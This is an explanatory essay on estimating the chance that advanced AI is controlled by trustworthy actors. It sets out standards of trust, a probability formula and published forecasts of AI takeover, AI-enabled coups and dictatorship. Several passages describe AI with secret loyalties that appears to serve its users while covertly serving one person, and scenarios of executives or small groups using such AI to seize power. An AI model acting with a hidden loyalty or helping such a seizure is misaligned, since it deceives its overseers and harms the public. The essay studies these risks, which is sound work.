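# The probability that advanced AI ends up controlled by trustworthy actors: how to estimate it and what estimates exist

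## The question and the basic ideas behind it

Several companies are trying to build AI that can do AI research on its own. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a hypothetical example of what might follow. In 2029, a company called Apex develops AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Each generation of AI builds a better one, rivals follow within months, and the US government puts all the country's AI development under a council of officials and company executives. Apex secures three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. By 2032, the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers, and someone has to decide what work they should do.

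The probability that advanced AI ends up controlled by trustworthy actors is the probability that control of it falls to people or institutions who meet a stated standard of intentions, competence and accountability. Control means the effective power to decide how the most capable AI systems are trained and used, whoever holds the legal title. In the example, the council holds the title, but Apex holds much of the control because its models draft the council's proposals and evaluate its options.

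### Transformative AI, alignment and the intelligence explosion

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because this definition is about effects, a system could meet it without resembling a human mind. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Many writers place artificial general intelligence, or AGI, somewhere short of superintelligence. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use the term AGI for AI that outperforms at least 90 per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

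Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. This is hard because developers train a modern AI on examples and on scores for its behaviour, rather than writing its goals down line by line. The goals it learns may differ from the ones they had in mind.

An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress that comes from AI doing the research that improves AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse base their case for one on growth rates. Total human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. On their figures from early 2025, the total intellectual work that AI systems can do was growing more than 500 times as fast. This makes little difference to research as a whole while AI's share is tiny. Once AI's total rivals the human total, the combined total starts to grow at close to AI's rate, and they expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.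 The argument depends on AI being able to substitute for human researchers, and they expect a smaller speed-up in fields that rely on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

To show how such a pace would affect decisions, they imagine the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to reply to Khrushchev. Elections and court cases, the usual means by which the public corrects whoever is in charge, would not speed up along with the technology.

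No developer had fully automated its research by December 2026, and people still set the direction of the work. But Dario Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Amodei, who runs one of those companies, Anthropic, thinks another year or two on the same trend would probably bring "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

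### Why control of AI could matter more than control of earlier technologies

Earlier machines also shifted power. The printing press helped to shift it from the church to city merchants, as 80,000 Hours points out, and factory machines shifted it from landowners to capitalists. But each of those inventions replaced a narrow range of work, and its owner still needed people for everything else. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Anyone attempting something on that scale has to recruit workers and convince them that the project is good, or at least tolerable. AI that replaced many kinds of labour at once would make both steps unnecessary.

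In politics, this need for other people has checked rulers' power. Anyone trying to take or keep power illegally has needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and citizens to comply, and the attempt fails when enough of them refuse. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues warn that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might have refused. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei applies the point to existing dictatorships, whose repression is limited by what the people carrying it out are willing to do. His main fear about fully autonomous weapons is that there could be too few "fingers on the button", with a handful of people able to operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

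Rulers also depend on other people for money. Citizens who are healthy and reasonably content work more productively, pay more tax and rebel less, so even a selfish government has some reason to look after them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) draws a comparison with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and respond less to their citizens because they do not need their taxes. A state that drew its revenue from AI companies and its administration from AI systems could also gradually become less responsive to its citizens. This could happen without a coup, and elections might well continue.

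History supports the argument about soldiers only in part. Many soldiers have fired on crowds when ordered to, and 80,000 Hours notes several cases in which a few battalions seized power by persuading other forces not to intervene. A coup therefore needs only a few active helpers if many others stand aside, so the need for human cooperation is a weaker check than the talk of mass cooperation suggests. Still, the people who stood aside could have chosen otherwise, and their choice would matter much less against an army of machines that obeyed one person. How much less depends on how far automation goes, because a regime whose drones need human mechanics still depends on the mechanics' cooperation.

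One response is to build the refusal into the AI. In its constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have always required, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) likewise compares such an AI to soldiers who refuse illegal orders, and says a superintelligence would need to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions.

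The difficulty is that a model's refusal comes from training that its developer controls. Soldiers come from families and schools that the army does not run, and each makes up his own mind. A developer can retrain its models, and the many copies it runs will tend to decide alike. Trained refusal could well stop a customer or an official who has no access to the training, but it offers much less protection against the people who direct the training, unless somebody outside the company can check what they have done.

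### Three outcomes that people often run together

Advanced AI could lead to at least three outcomes for who holds control. In an AI takeover, AI systems hold control against human wishes, and no humans do. In the other two, humans hold control, but the outcomes differ in who those humans are and what constrains them. They might be a clique that has seized a state, for example, or an elected government that courts and voters can still restrain. Much discussion of AI risk treats humans staying in control as the good outcome, which groups these two together.

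MacAskill and Moorhouse list human takeover, "by whoever controls superintelligence", as a danger in its own right. They object to a view they find common among people who expect superintelligence, that everything depends on alignment. On that view, either we fail at alignment and AI permanently disempowers humanity, or we succeed and use aligned AI to solve our remaining problems. I think the definition of alignment shows why they are right to treat human takeover as a separate danger.

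 An aligned AI pursues the goals that its developers intend, and its developers may intend that it obey one man.

In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a fictional scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, a chief executive takes control even though developers have solved alignment. The AI does what the executive wants at every step. The scenario also assumes that confirming an AI's goals is harder than instilling them, that the executive's company has a commanding lead, and that the executive is hungry for power. The AI in the scenario is secretly loyal to the executive, but AI built openly to obey one leader, or exclusive access to the best systems, could also let one person take control.

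The group concedes that its first two assumptions are in tension, since a developer who cannot inspect an AI's goals will struggle to know whether it has the intended ones. It also points out that an executive using loyal AI would look much the same from outside as an AI using a gullible executive, so an aspiring dictator would have to be very sure which was happening.

If every developer of the most capable systems solves alignment, AI takeover is no longer a possible outcome, but human control could still be good or bad. Solving alignment might even make a human takeover easier, because a person using AI to seize power needs it to obey reliably. If alignment instead proves so hard that governments have to coordinate a slowdown, AI Futures Project expects the accompanying oversight to make a takeover by a chief executive less likely. Anyone estimating the probabilities of these outcomes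 therefore has to account for the dependence between them.

Some people use "alignment" more broadly, to mean that AI serves the interests of humanity as a whole. Solving alignment in this sense would settle far more, but somebody would still have to decide what those interests are and train the AI to serve them.

### The OpenAI emails

Worry about who would control advanced AI predates the technology that now makes it pressing, and it shaped the founding of OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT. The founders' emails became public through OpenAI's posts and Musk v. Altman, co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In May 2015, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other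 than Google to do it first". Google owned DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory. In a 2016 email quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*, Musk complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

Within two years the founders had the same suspicion of one another. OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit, but by the summer of 2017 its leaders, including Musk, agreed that it needed a for-profit company to raise money for computing power. OpenAI (2024), in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, reports that Musk demanded majority equity, absolute control and the post of chief executive. On September 20 two other co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, replied in an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that the proposed terms gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the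 AGI". OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", they argued, so it made no sense to create "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AGI, but they answered that the negotiation had shown how much control mattered to him, and that he might keep it whatever he intended now.

Musk had also argued that the others' ability to leave was their greatest power. Sutskever and Brockman disagreed because they thought that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter more than any individual in it. This is the earlier argument about refusal, applied to a single firm. In the same email, they wrote that they had not been able to fully trust Altman's judgements, and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Musk replied nine minutes later, ending with "Discussions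 are over." He resigned as co-chair the following February.

The emails need careful reading because OpenAI chose which ones to publish, and did so during a lawsuit to discredit Musk's case. One of them also complicates the charge of absolute control. A week before the break, Musk had written that he would have initial control but that "this will change quickly", and had sketched a board of perhaps sixteen people on which his influence would fall to 25 per cent. Sutskever and Brockman doubted that a promise to give up control later was worth much. The court did not settle who had been faithful to the founding purpose. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge dismissed the claims on that ground.

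### Who might hold control

Companies and national governments remain the most obvious candidates to control advanced AI. In July 2017 Brockman sketched a path for OpenAI that included both. It would go from a nonprofit to a for-profit company and then to a "Government project", with question marks for the date. AI companies train the most capable models, know best how to use them, and own or rent the datacentres. According to Amodei, they mainly lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. Governments have both, along with armies and the legal power to take over a project.

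Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party controlling advanced AI, because the party combines strong AI capabilities with autocratic rule and a high-tech surveillance state. He ranks democracies second, ahead of AI companies, because AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around the safeguards that keep its army and intelligence services from turning on its own people. *The Manhattan Trap* is more pessimistic about the United States, arguing that even if the US won a race to superintelligence, liberal democracy would be unlikely to survive the resulting distribution of power.

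A coalition could also control advanced AI. Amodei favours one made up of the United States and its democratic allies, strong enough in AI to defend themselves and contain autocracies. Governments in a coalition can object to one another's conduct, but they may disagree about when to use the coalition's power, and the coalition would still have an enormous advantage over everyone outside it.

The remaining possibility is that nobody holds control alone, because many rivals have AI of similar strength. MacAskill and Moorhouse would encourage this by spreading datacentres and the semiconductor supply chain across democratic countries and by keeping the best AI available to many parties. Competition could help by giving customers access to increasingly capable models, and so could an intelligence explosion that stalled and let those behind catch up. But Amodei notes that a balance between states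 does not protect the people inside them. Each state could still use AI to repress a population that has no comparable AI.

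## Defining trustworthy control and splitting the question into parts

Two people could agree on every fact about the council in the Apex example and still give very different probabilities that it is trustworthy. One might mean only that the council will not massacre anyone, while the other means that the public could remove it. They might also be thinking of different dates, such as the council's first year and its twentieth. And one might leave out the chance that the AI systems themselves take over, treating that as a separate problem. The probability is undefined until someone specifies a standard of trust, a date or level of AI capability, and whether the estimate assumes that AI takeover does not happen.

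Whether an estimate includes the possibility of AI takeover can change the answer a lot. Suppose someone thinks that humans have a 70 per cent chance of keeping control of AI, and that if they do, there is a 50 per cent chance that control ends up with trustworthy people. That person could answer 50 per cent, which is the conditional probability of trustworthy control given that humans keep control, or 35 per cent, which also accounts for the chance that they lose it. Both figures are legitimate, but they answer different questions, so the difference between them is not a disagreement.

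An estimate for a fixed date, such as 2035, mixes the chance that trustworthy actors control transformative AI with the chance that it exists by then. Tying the estimate to a milestone instead, such as the first AI that can do all the work of AI research, avoids this problem, although experts may disagree about whether a given system qualifies.

Control can also change hands after AI reaches the chosen level. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a few people could use AI to seize a state, identifies three new risks. Leaders could staff a government or army with AI that has a singular loyalty, meaning that its developers openly built it to obey one leader and not the law. AI could have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve its users while serving one person or group. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems. Singular and secret loyalties depend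 on governments and armies deploying the AI, which could happen years after a company builds it. An estimate therefore needs a starting point, such as when AI reaches the chosen level, and a later date for judging who controls it.

The choice of that later date can change who counts as in control. Forethought describes plotters who carry out a coup using AI that secretly has its own goals, and who hold power only until the AI takes it from them. The outcome would count as a human dictatorship a month after the coup but might count as an AI takeover ten years later.

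### What makes someone trustworthy

The standard of trust needs a more precise definition, because people can deserve trust in several ways. Trust is an attitude, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the person or institution being relied on, and one often exists without the other. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) gives the example of Bernie Madoff, who defrauded hundreds of people of billions of dollars over almost two decades. His clients trusted him, and if they had trusted him more, they would only have lost more money. A poll showing that the public trusts a company or government with AI is therefore poor evidence that the trust is deserved.

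The philosopher Onora O'Neill judges trustworthiness by honesty, competence and reliability. A trustworthy actor in control of AI would be honest in its claims and commitments, competent at the tasks it takes on, and reliably both. Competence matters because good intentions would not help much if a government let thieves copy its most capable AI. Reliability matters more than usual when a single lapse could have permanent effects.

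Trustworthiness is also specific to a task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* quotes political scientist Russell Hardin's formula, "A trusts B to do X". In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill (2002) says she might trust her doctor with a sore throat but not with a heart attack. Here, X is controlling transformative AI, which nobody has done before. A company that has protected its customers' data for ten years has earned trust in that task, but its record is weak evidence about how its leaders would use an AI workforce larger than any country's.

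O'Neill calls honesty, competence and reliability indispensable, but she does not claim that they are enough. A ruler who announced a plan to persecute a minority and then carried it out efficiently and on schedule would have all three. A definition of trustworthy control therefore also needs a condition about motives.

Hardin bases trustworthiness on self-interest. In his "encapsulated interest" account, you are trustworthy to me if you want our relationship to continue and therefore have your own reasons to look after my interests. For example, a shopkeeper who wants me to come back has a reason not to cheat me. The account suits dealings with people whose private feelings we don't know, but it works only while the powerful need everyone else. If AI workers funded the state and AI soldiers defended it, a government could stop looking after its citizens without any change in its officials'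 characters.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows a different weakness. An employer treats the women on his staff reasonably well, but only because he wants to keep them around to fantasise about. He is reliable, yet the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. That motive is relevant to a forecaster because it helps to predict what he will do if circumstances change, for instance if he loses interest in the women. Transformative AI would be a very large change in circumstances, so it matters why today's leaders behave well when they do.

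The philosopher Annette Baier based trustworthiness on goodwill instead. In her view, a trustworthy person cares about those who rely on her, and could continue to care even if she no longer needed them. Critics reply that goodwill is unnecessary, because we trust strangers without assuming they have any, and insufficient, because someone can be reliably benevolent while holding values we do not share. For example, a ruler might sincerely want everyone to be happy but believe that only one religion could make them so.

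*Finding Trust in Government*, a paper in the *Journal of Social Philosophy*, argues against Hardin that people can trust a government even if they cannot calculate its representatives' interests. That seems right, and one likely reason is that citizens know something about the rules officials work under.

### Character and constraints

People may trust a leader's character, expecting good behaviour even if nobody could prevent bad behaviour, or they may trust constraints, expecting courts, voters, colleagues or rivals to step in if the leader behaves badly.

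In an estimate of who will control AI, both character and constraints count towards trustworthiness, because the point is whether good behaviour will last, and constraints can make it last as well as character can. Some philosophers, though, would not call reliance on constraints trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that, past a certain point, the more we monitor people the less we trust them. *Trust, Distrust, and Power* cites Hardin's case of a man holding a gun to someone's head, who can be nearly certain of obedience but is not trusting anybody.

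James Madison made the classic case for constraints in *The Federalist 51* (1788). He argued that angels would need no government, but that a government run by men must be able to control the governed and must also control itself. He considered elections the main safeguard, but thought experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions". He proposed giving the officials in each branch both the means and a personal motive to resist the other branches, so that ambition would "counteract ambition". He also argued that, as far as possible, no branch should appoint another's members or control their pay, and that each branch's defences should match the danger of attack.

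The Apex council does badly on both counts. Apex supplies the AI advisers that the other members rely on, much as if one branch of government hired the staff of the others. A legislature or court without comparably capable AI could not defend itself in proportion to the danger, whatever its formal powers.

Madison also considered the opposite remedy, a ruler independent of society who could protect the weak against an unjust majority. He thought this "a precarious security", because such a ruler might just as easily side with the majority or turn against everyone. The same objection applies to any plan for a wise person or small group to take charge of AI for everyone's good.

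Constraints also have a weakness, because somebody has to trust the people who enforce them, such as the auditors who check accounts and the police who investigate crimes. O'Neill concludes that the old question of who guards the guardians has no complete answer, because every guarantee is incomplete and in the end rests on trust. Likewise, an inspector who tests a company's AI for secret loyalties must be honest and competent. O'Neill also doubts that laws and individual choice can secure trustworthiness without a good institutional culture, in which staff check on one another and object when someone breaks a standard. She thinks too much regulation encourages a culture of mere compliance instead.

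The term "power structure" still suggests constraints, because it covers the rules and checks that bind the people and institutions in control as well as those people and institutions themselves. Much of a power structure outlasts the people in it. Boards replace chief executives and voters replace presidents, so a probability based on one leader's decency would no longer hold once that leader left. Sutskever and Brockman reasoned similarly when they objected to Musk's terms for OpenAI.

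Constraints are also easier to observe than how leaders would behave without them, which outsiders cannot see while the constraints still bind. O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, points out that untrustworthy people have to hide that they are untrustworthy, because a false promise fails if everyone can see through it. A leader who planned to abuse AI would therefore make much the same speeches as one who did not. But outsiders can read a company's charter, find out who appoints its board, and check whether a government obeys court rulings that go against it.

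### Three standards of trust

A power structure meets the low standard if it commits no atrocities, such as mass killing or enslavement, and does not become a permanent tyranny. Tyranny here means oppressive rule, so an unelected ruler is not automatically a tyrant.

The middle standard adds accountability. The people a power structure affects must be able to find out what it is doing with AI and correct it, by replacing those in charge or reversing their decisions.

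A power structure meets the high standard if it avoids the disasters that the low standard rules out and is also likely to lead to a very good long-run future, in which people achieve much of the good that advanced technology makes possible.

Suppose the head of Apex uses the AI advisers to push the rest of the council aside, and then rules kindly. She ends poverty, persecutes no one and lets people live more or less as they like, but nobody can remove or overrule her. She meets the low standard for as long as she rules this way, but forecasting whether she will continue is difficult because she might be in power for a long time. Forethought warns that AI could let a coup's leaders stay in power indefinitely and replace even their closest allies. An estimate would have to cover how she might change over decades with nobody able to contradict her, and who would inherit the AI.

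She fails the middle standard from the day she takes over, however well she rules, because everyone lives well only with her permission.

Whether she meets the high standard depends on her long-term plans and on whether she notices her mistakes. She might do better than a quarrelling parliament if she has good values and takes advice. But if she is kind and wrong about what makes a life worth living, nobody else can correct the error, and it might become a lock-in, an arrangement of power or values that nobody can undo.

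An actor can therefore meet either the middle or the high standard without meeting the other. The dictator could in principle meet the high standard while failing the middle one, and an elected world government could meet the middle standard while failing the high one if its voters freely chose a mediocre future. Both standards include the low one, so the low standard is at least as likely to be met as either of them. The middle standard could be more or less likely to be met than the high one.

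The middle standard also requires deciding who counts as affected. An American government that answers only to American voters answers to about 4 per cent of the people its AI could affect. Madison's worry about majorities applies within a country, since members of a minority may have the vote and still be unable to correct anything.

Accountability also has to work in practice. O'Neill thinks it should give those in charge a reason to behave well and give outsiders evidence for judging whether they have. She complains that some systems do neither. School league tables, for example, give schools a reason to choose easier exams. A council could likewise publish thousands of pages about its AI without enabling any citizen to judge it.

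Some people who disagree about who should control AI may be applying different standards, in which case they could both be right. One person may think almost anyone would use such power tolerably well because few people want a massacre, which bears on the low standard. Another may think no small group should ever hold it because nobody could correct the group, which bears on the middle standard.

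### The formula

Once someone has chosen the standard and the dates, the probability splits into parts:

P = H × Σ pᵢ × [(1 − sᵢ) × tᵢ + sᵢ × uᵢ]

P is the probability that control of AI meets the chosen standard on the date of judgement. Each i stands for a possible holder of control at the starting point, such as a company, a national government or a coalition, and Σ means adding up the results for all of them. The other letters are:

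- H, the probability that humans keep control of AI up to the date of judgement
- pᵢ, the probability that holder i has control at the starting point, if humans keep control
- sᵢ, the probability that a small group then seizes control from holder i
- tᵢ, the probability that holder i meets the standard if nobody seizes control
- uᵢ, the probability that the seizers meet the standard if they do seize control

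The part in square brackets is an average of tᵢ and uᵢ, weighted by how likely a seizure is. The holders must not overlap, and together they must cover every way humans could keep control, so that the pᵢ add up to 1. One entry therefore has to cover the case where many rivals have AI of similar strength and nobody holds control alone. Setting H to 1 assumes away AI takeover and every other way humans could lose control.

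Keeping control, in the sense H requires, means more than surviving. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define permanent disempowerment as humanity's permanent loss of both meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic means of regaining it. They note that people could remain alive and prosperous in that condition. On their account, delegating work to AI does not amount to permanent disempowerment if humans can still make the important decisions, replace the systems and revise the arrangement.

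People might lose those abilities gradually and willingly, without any AI acting against their wishes. That would be a loss of control but not an AI takeover, so subtracting only the probability of takeover from 1 gives too high a value for H.

The formula is exact even if the parts depend on one another, as long as every letter after H is estimated as a conditional probability. So pᵢ is the chance that holder i has control among the futures in which humans keep it, which may differ from the chance among all futures. Suppose a government project would take more precautions against AI takeover than racing companies would. Government control would then be more common among the futures in which humans keep control than among all futures, and an estimator who overlooked this would give governments too little weight.

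Changing the standard for trustworthiness changes only tᵢ and uᵢ. Two people can therefore use the same estimates of who will get control and how likely a coup is, even if one defines trustworthiness in terms of massacres and the other in terms of elections.

The bracket equals tᵢ − sᵢ × (tᵢ − uᵢ), so the chance of a seizure matters in proportion to how much worse the seizers would be than the holder they replace. If the holder was bad enough, a seizure could even raise P. Someone who expects a lone ruler to do about as well as an elected government can almost ignore coups when calculating P. By the middle standard, uᵢ is probably close to zero, because people who seize control seldom do so to let others correct them. A coup would then remove nearly all of the holder's chance of success.

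Estimating tᵢ and uᵢ also takes different kinds of evidence. An institution that still holds control is subject to the checks that came with it, so tᵢ depends heavily on constraints. People who have seized control have probably removed most of those checks, so uᵢ depends mainly on their character.

### One branch in words

One branch, for example, covers control by a council of officials and executives like the one that oversees Apex. The starting point is the arrival of AI that can do all the work of AI research, and the estimator judges the result by the middle standard ten years later. The estimator first estimates pᵢ, the probability that such a council holds control at the start, given that humans keep control.

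In some futures on this branch, the council keeps control for the full ten years. These count as successes if legislators, courts and the public can find out how the council directs its AI workers and can make it change how it does so. One reason to set tᵢ lower is that council members learn about the AI from Apex, the company with the most to gain from their approval, and outsiders know even less.

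In the rest of these futures, a few people seize control from the council. Executives at Apex might do it through advisers secretly loyal to them, or a president might replace officials with AI that obeys only the president. Forethought considers the risk of a coup significantly higher when a single project develops all the most capable AI. Putting a country's whole AI effort under one council brings it closer to that situation, so sᵢ should probably be higher here than for a group of competing companies. By the middle standard, uᵢ is the chance that whoever seized control has given it up, or accepted real checks on it, by the end of the ten years.

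For each possible holder, the estimator multiplies tᵢ by the chance that nobody seizes control and uᵢ by the chance that somebody does, adds the two products, and multiplies the sum by pᵢ. The estimator then adds the results for all holders and multiplies the total by H.

Some cases are hard to classify. Apex has much of the council's control in practice, so the estimator must decide whether the company or the council is the holder. If one person owns and runs the company that has control, there may be nobody to seize it from. In that case sᵢ is close to zero, and tᵢ has to include the risk that this person abuses the power.

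### A single guess or a list of scenarios

A forecaster could instead make one overall guess without splitting the question into parts. That guess can include considerations that none of the parts covers well, such as a general sense of how societies have coped with new technologies. It also avoids the errors that build up from multiplying several uncertain estimates.

Nobody can tell from a single probability what assumptions it rests on. Two people may both answer 40 per cent for different reasons: one fears AI takeover but trusts governments, while the other thinks alignment is easy but fears coups. If a legislature banned armies from using AI that obeys a single leader, the person worried about coups should raise their estimate more than the other, but neither could work out by how much from the 40 per cent alone.

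A concrete scenario, such as the story of Apex, shows how one event could lead to another. Writing one can also expose conflicting assumptions, as AI Futures Project found with its story about a chief executive and a secretly loyal AI. The formula represents sequences of events much more crudely, with a single step for seizure and no separate place for a coup followed by a counter-coup.

Scenarios alone do not give a probability. Each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to come true, and any list of scenarios omits the futures that nobody thought to write down. Those may include many of the good ones, because a future in which courts and voters keep doing their jobs is less interesting to write about.

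Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying general factors such as capability and autonomy into one universal measure of risk, because different factors matter on different routes to catastrophe. This objection bears on the formula here, though giving each holder its own values of s, t and u partly answers it. But sᵢ still combines routes as different as a general staging a coup and an executive hiding a loyalty in an AI, and expertise in military history may not help in estimating the second. An estimator may have to split sᵢ further and find separate evidence for each route.

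Sienicki and Sienicki also insist that each step towards a catastrophe needs its own argument, since evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole chain. This favours splitting the question over making a single guess, because specialists can then correct the parts they know about. Scenarios can still help estimate those parts. For example, writing out exactly what Apex's executives would have to do, and who might notice, helps in estimating sᵢ for the council. An overall guess made before the calculation can serve as a check. If the guess was 60 per cent and the formula gives 10 per cent, the estimator should look for a part that is badly wrong or something the guess left out.

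## Published estimates and what each one measures

Nobody seems to have published a probability that trustworthy people or institutions will control advanced AI. Most published figures are for failures, such as AI taking over or a few people seizing a country. Each helps estimate only some of the formula's variables, and most need converting first because they apply to different dates and conditions.

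### The nearest things to a direct estimate

The closest estimate comes from Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' forecasts. Its question *Will there be a positive transition...?* (2020) is about the arrival of AI far smarter than humans. In April 2025 the combined forecast of 423 people was 50.8 per cent, with a range from 22 to 75 per cent. But a positive transition could happen under a kind dictator, or under benevolent AI that no human controls, so the forecast does not estimate P by the middle standard, which requires accountability. The question also stays open until 2300, and few of the forecasters can expect to live long enough to learn how accurate they were.

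Another question on the site gives forecasters more specific outcomes. The computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI*, described five ways that AI might develop. In AI-Fizzle, AI has no huge impact. In Futurama it brings great advances, and in AI-Dystopia it brings great harm, but in both of these our civilisation recognisably continues. In Singularia autonomous AIs act as "benevolent gods", and in Paperclipalypse AI causes human extinction or something similar. Forecasters have put probabilities on all five, in Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) and in a betting market, Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*

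| World | Metaculus, July 2025, for 2050 | Manifold, for 2150 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 11.8% | 10% |
| Futurama | 27.1% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.7% | 9% |
| Singularia | 20% | 38% |
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5% | 7% |

These figures can be roughly converted into the terms of the formula. The conversion excludes AI-Fizzle, because transformative AI never arrives in it. Singularia is a good future, but AI is in charge there, so it counts against H, the probability that humans keep control. Humans keep control in the other two worlds, Futurama and AI-Dystopia. On the Metaculus figures, H is about 59 per cent, and Futurama makes up 52 per cent of that, which gives a product of 31 per cent. On Manifold's figures, H is 50 per cent and Futurama's share is 80 per cent, which gives 40 per cent.

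Counting Singularia as a success gives 53 per cent on Metaculus and 82 per cent on Manifold. These estimates therefore depend more on whether a good outcome requires humans to be in charge than on which website one uses.

Neither product is really an estimate of P. Manifold's summary describes Futurama by AI's effects and doesn't specify who controls the AI, so a prosperous country under a permanent ruler might qualify. Forecasters also have little incentive to be accurate. Manifold's moderators will settle the market in 2150, and according to its description, both sites' dates are too late for anyone betting for profit.

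### Coups and dictatorships

In a July 2025 podcast interview, Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments*, Forethought researcher Tom Davidson estimated the probability of an AI-enabled coup, in which AI replaces the human supporters a plotter would otherwise need. He guessed "10% or something" for the United States over the next thirty years. If he ignored AI and considered only existing political trends, he would have said around 2 per cent. The transcript is in a rebroadcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*.

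Davidson expected AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and then to improve even faster. He also thought that the two groups best placed to stage a coup faced too little restraint. He saw no interest in regulating American AI companies, and he thought the president was successfully using sophisticated legal strategies to increase his own power.

When the interviewer then asked about the next five years, Davidson gave no number. He would have seen no risk in so short a time if an intelligence explosion were impossible. Since one is possible, he could not rule out that AI would automate AI research within three years, that a few people would control superintelligence a year later, and that a coup would follow a year after that. Dividing his 10 per cent by six would not give a five-year figure, because he expects the danger to emerge and resolve itself within about four years, whenever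 it starts. He thinks it could almost vanish afterwards if governments and armies run on AI that maintains a balance of power.

Davidson's figure helps estimate s, the chance that a small group seizes control, when the US government is the holder. But s assumes that transformative AI has arrived, while his 10 per cent also covers futures in which it has not. If transformative AI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving within the thirty years, and all of the 8 points Davidson adds for AI come from futures where it arrives, then the added risk in those futures is 16 points. Adding the other 2 points of his estimate gives 18 per cent. If the chance of arrival is 80 per cent, the total is 12 per cent. Both totals are slightly too high, because Davidson thinks that more limited AI, such as today's drones and surveillance, could also help somebody take power.

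A country can also stop being a democracy without a coup, which is one reason some forecasts about the United States are much higher. For example, *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible* (2025) quotes a 25 per cent chance from Metaculus that the United States will not be a democracy by 2030.

In October 2025 AI Futures Project published its team members' guesses about the chance that the chief executive of an AI company uses AI to become effective dictator of the world. Assuming no AI takeover, the guesses ranged from 2 to 20 per cent. This range reflects disagreement among the members, not a margin of error around one estimate. The guesses exclude small groups, whose inclusion would raise the figures, and heads of state, whom the team also considers possible dictators. One of the team's reasons for hope is that a sufficiently worried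 government could prevent such a dictatorship more easily than misalignment. The team thinks prevention would eventually require tamper-proof oversight of everyone at the AI companies.

Because these guesses assume no AI takeover, they are close in form to s. Someone who gives AI takeover a 20 per cent chance would multiply them by 0.8 to get an overall probability of 1.6 to 16 per cent for such a dictatorship. But the guesses do not distinguish between futures by who already has control, so some of the probability may come from futures in which the executive's own company does, and that part belongs in t.

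*Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (will_aldred, 2024), a user's question on Metaculus, had an answer of 6 per cent from 59 forecasters by November 2025. Metaculus forecasters also gave a 6 per cent chance that a single AI company would dominate the world economy five years after AGI. Both forecasts are conditional on AGI not causing human extinction, according to Metaculus' introduction to the series, *Five Years After AGI* (2024). These forecasts are compatible with the AI Futures Project's higher guesses. In its scenario, the executive carries out no military coup. He rules from behind an elected president, whose advisers he gradually replaces with people loyal to him, so his company might never count as a military power.

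A 13 per cent figure from the same series answers the question *Five years after AGI, how much democracy will there be?* (will_aldred, 2024). It estimates the amount of democracy, but is easy to misread as the probability of democracy.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, who have strong records of accurate prediction, in May and June 2026. Assuming rapid progress, with AI that can match or surpass the best humans at both intellectual and physical tasks, the median expert gave roughly a 25 per cent chance that at least two of eight large democracies would turn authoritarian by 2040, and a 5 per cent chance that at least three would. The eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada. Without that assumption, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian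 states among the ten largest economies to stay at about two, China and Russia.

These estimates imply an average risk of at least about 7 per cent per country. The expected number of the eight countries that turn authoritarian equals the chance of at least one, plus the chance of at least two, plus the chance of at least three, and so on. The chance of at least one cannot be lower than the chance of at least two, so the expected number is at least 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.55. Dividing by eight gives the average. The true risk surely differs between countries, and the calculation treats the two medians as if they were one person's beliefs.

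This 7 per cent combines s and t, because a country can become authoritarian through a coup or through an elected government that gradually removes the checks on itself. The experts who gave higher figures argued that rapid progress would strengthen the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression, which could help bring about either.

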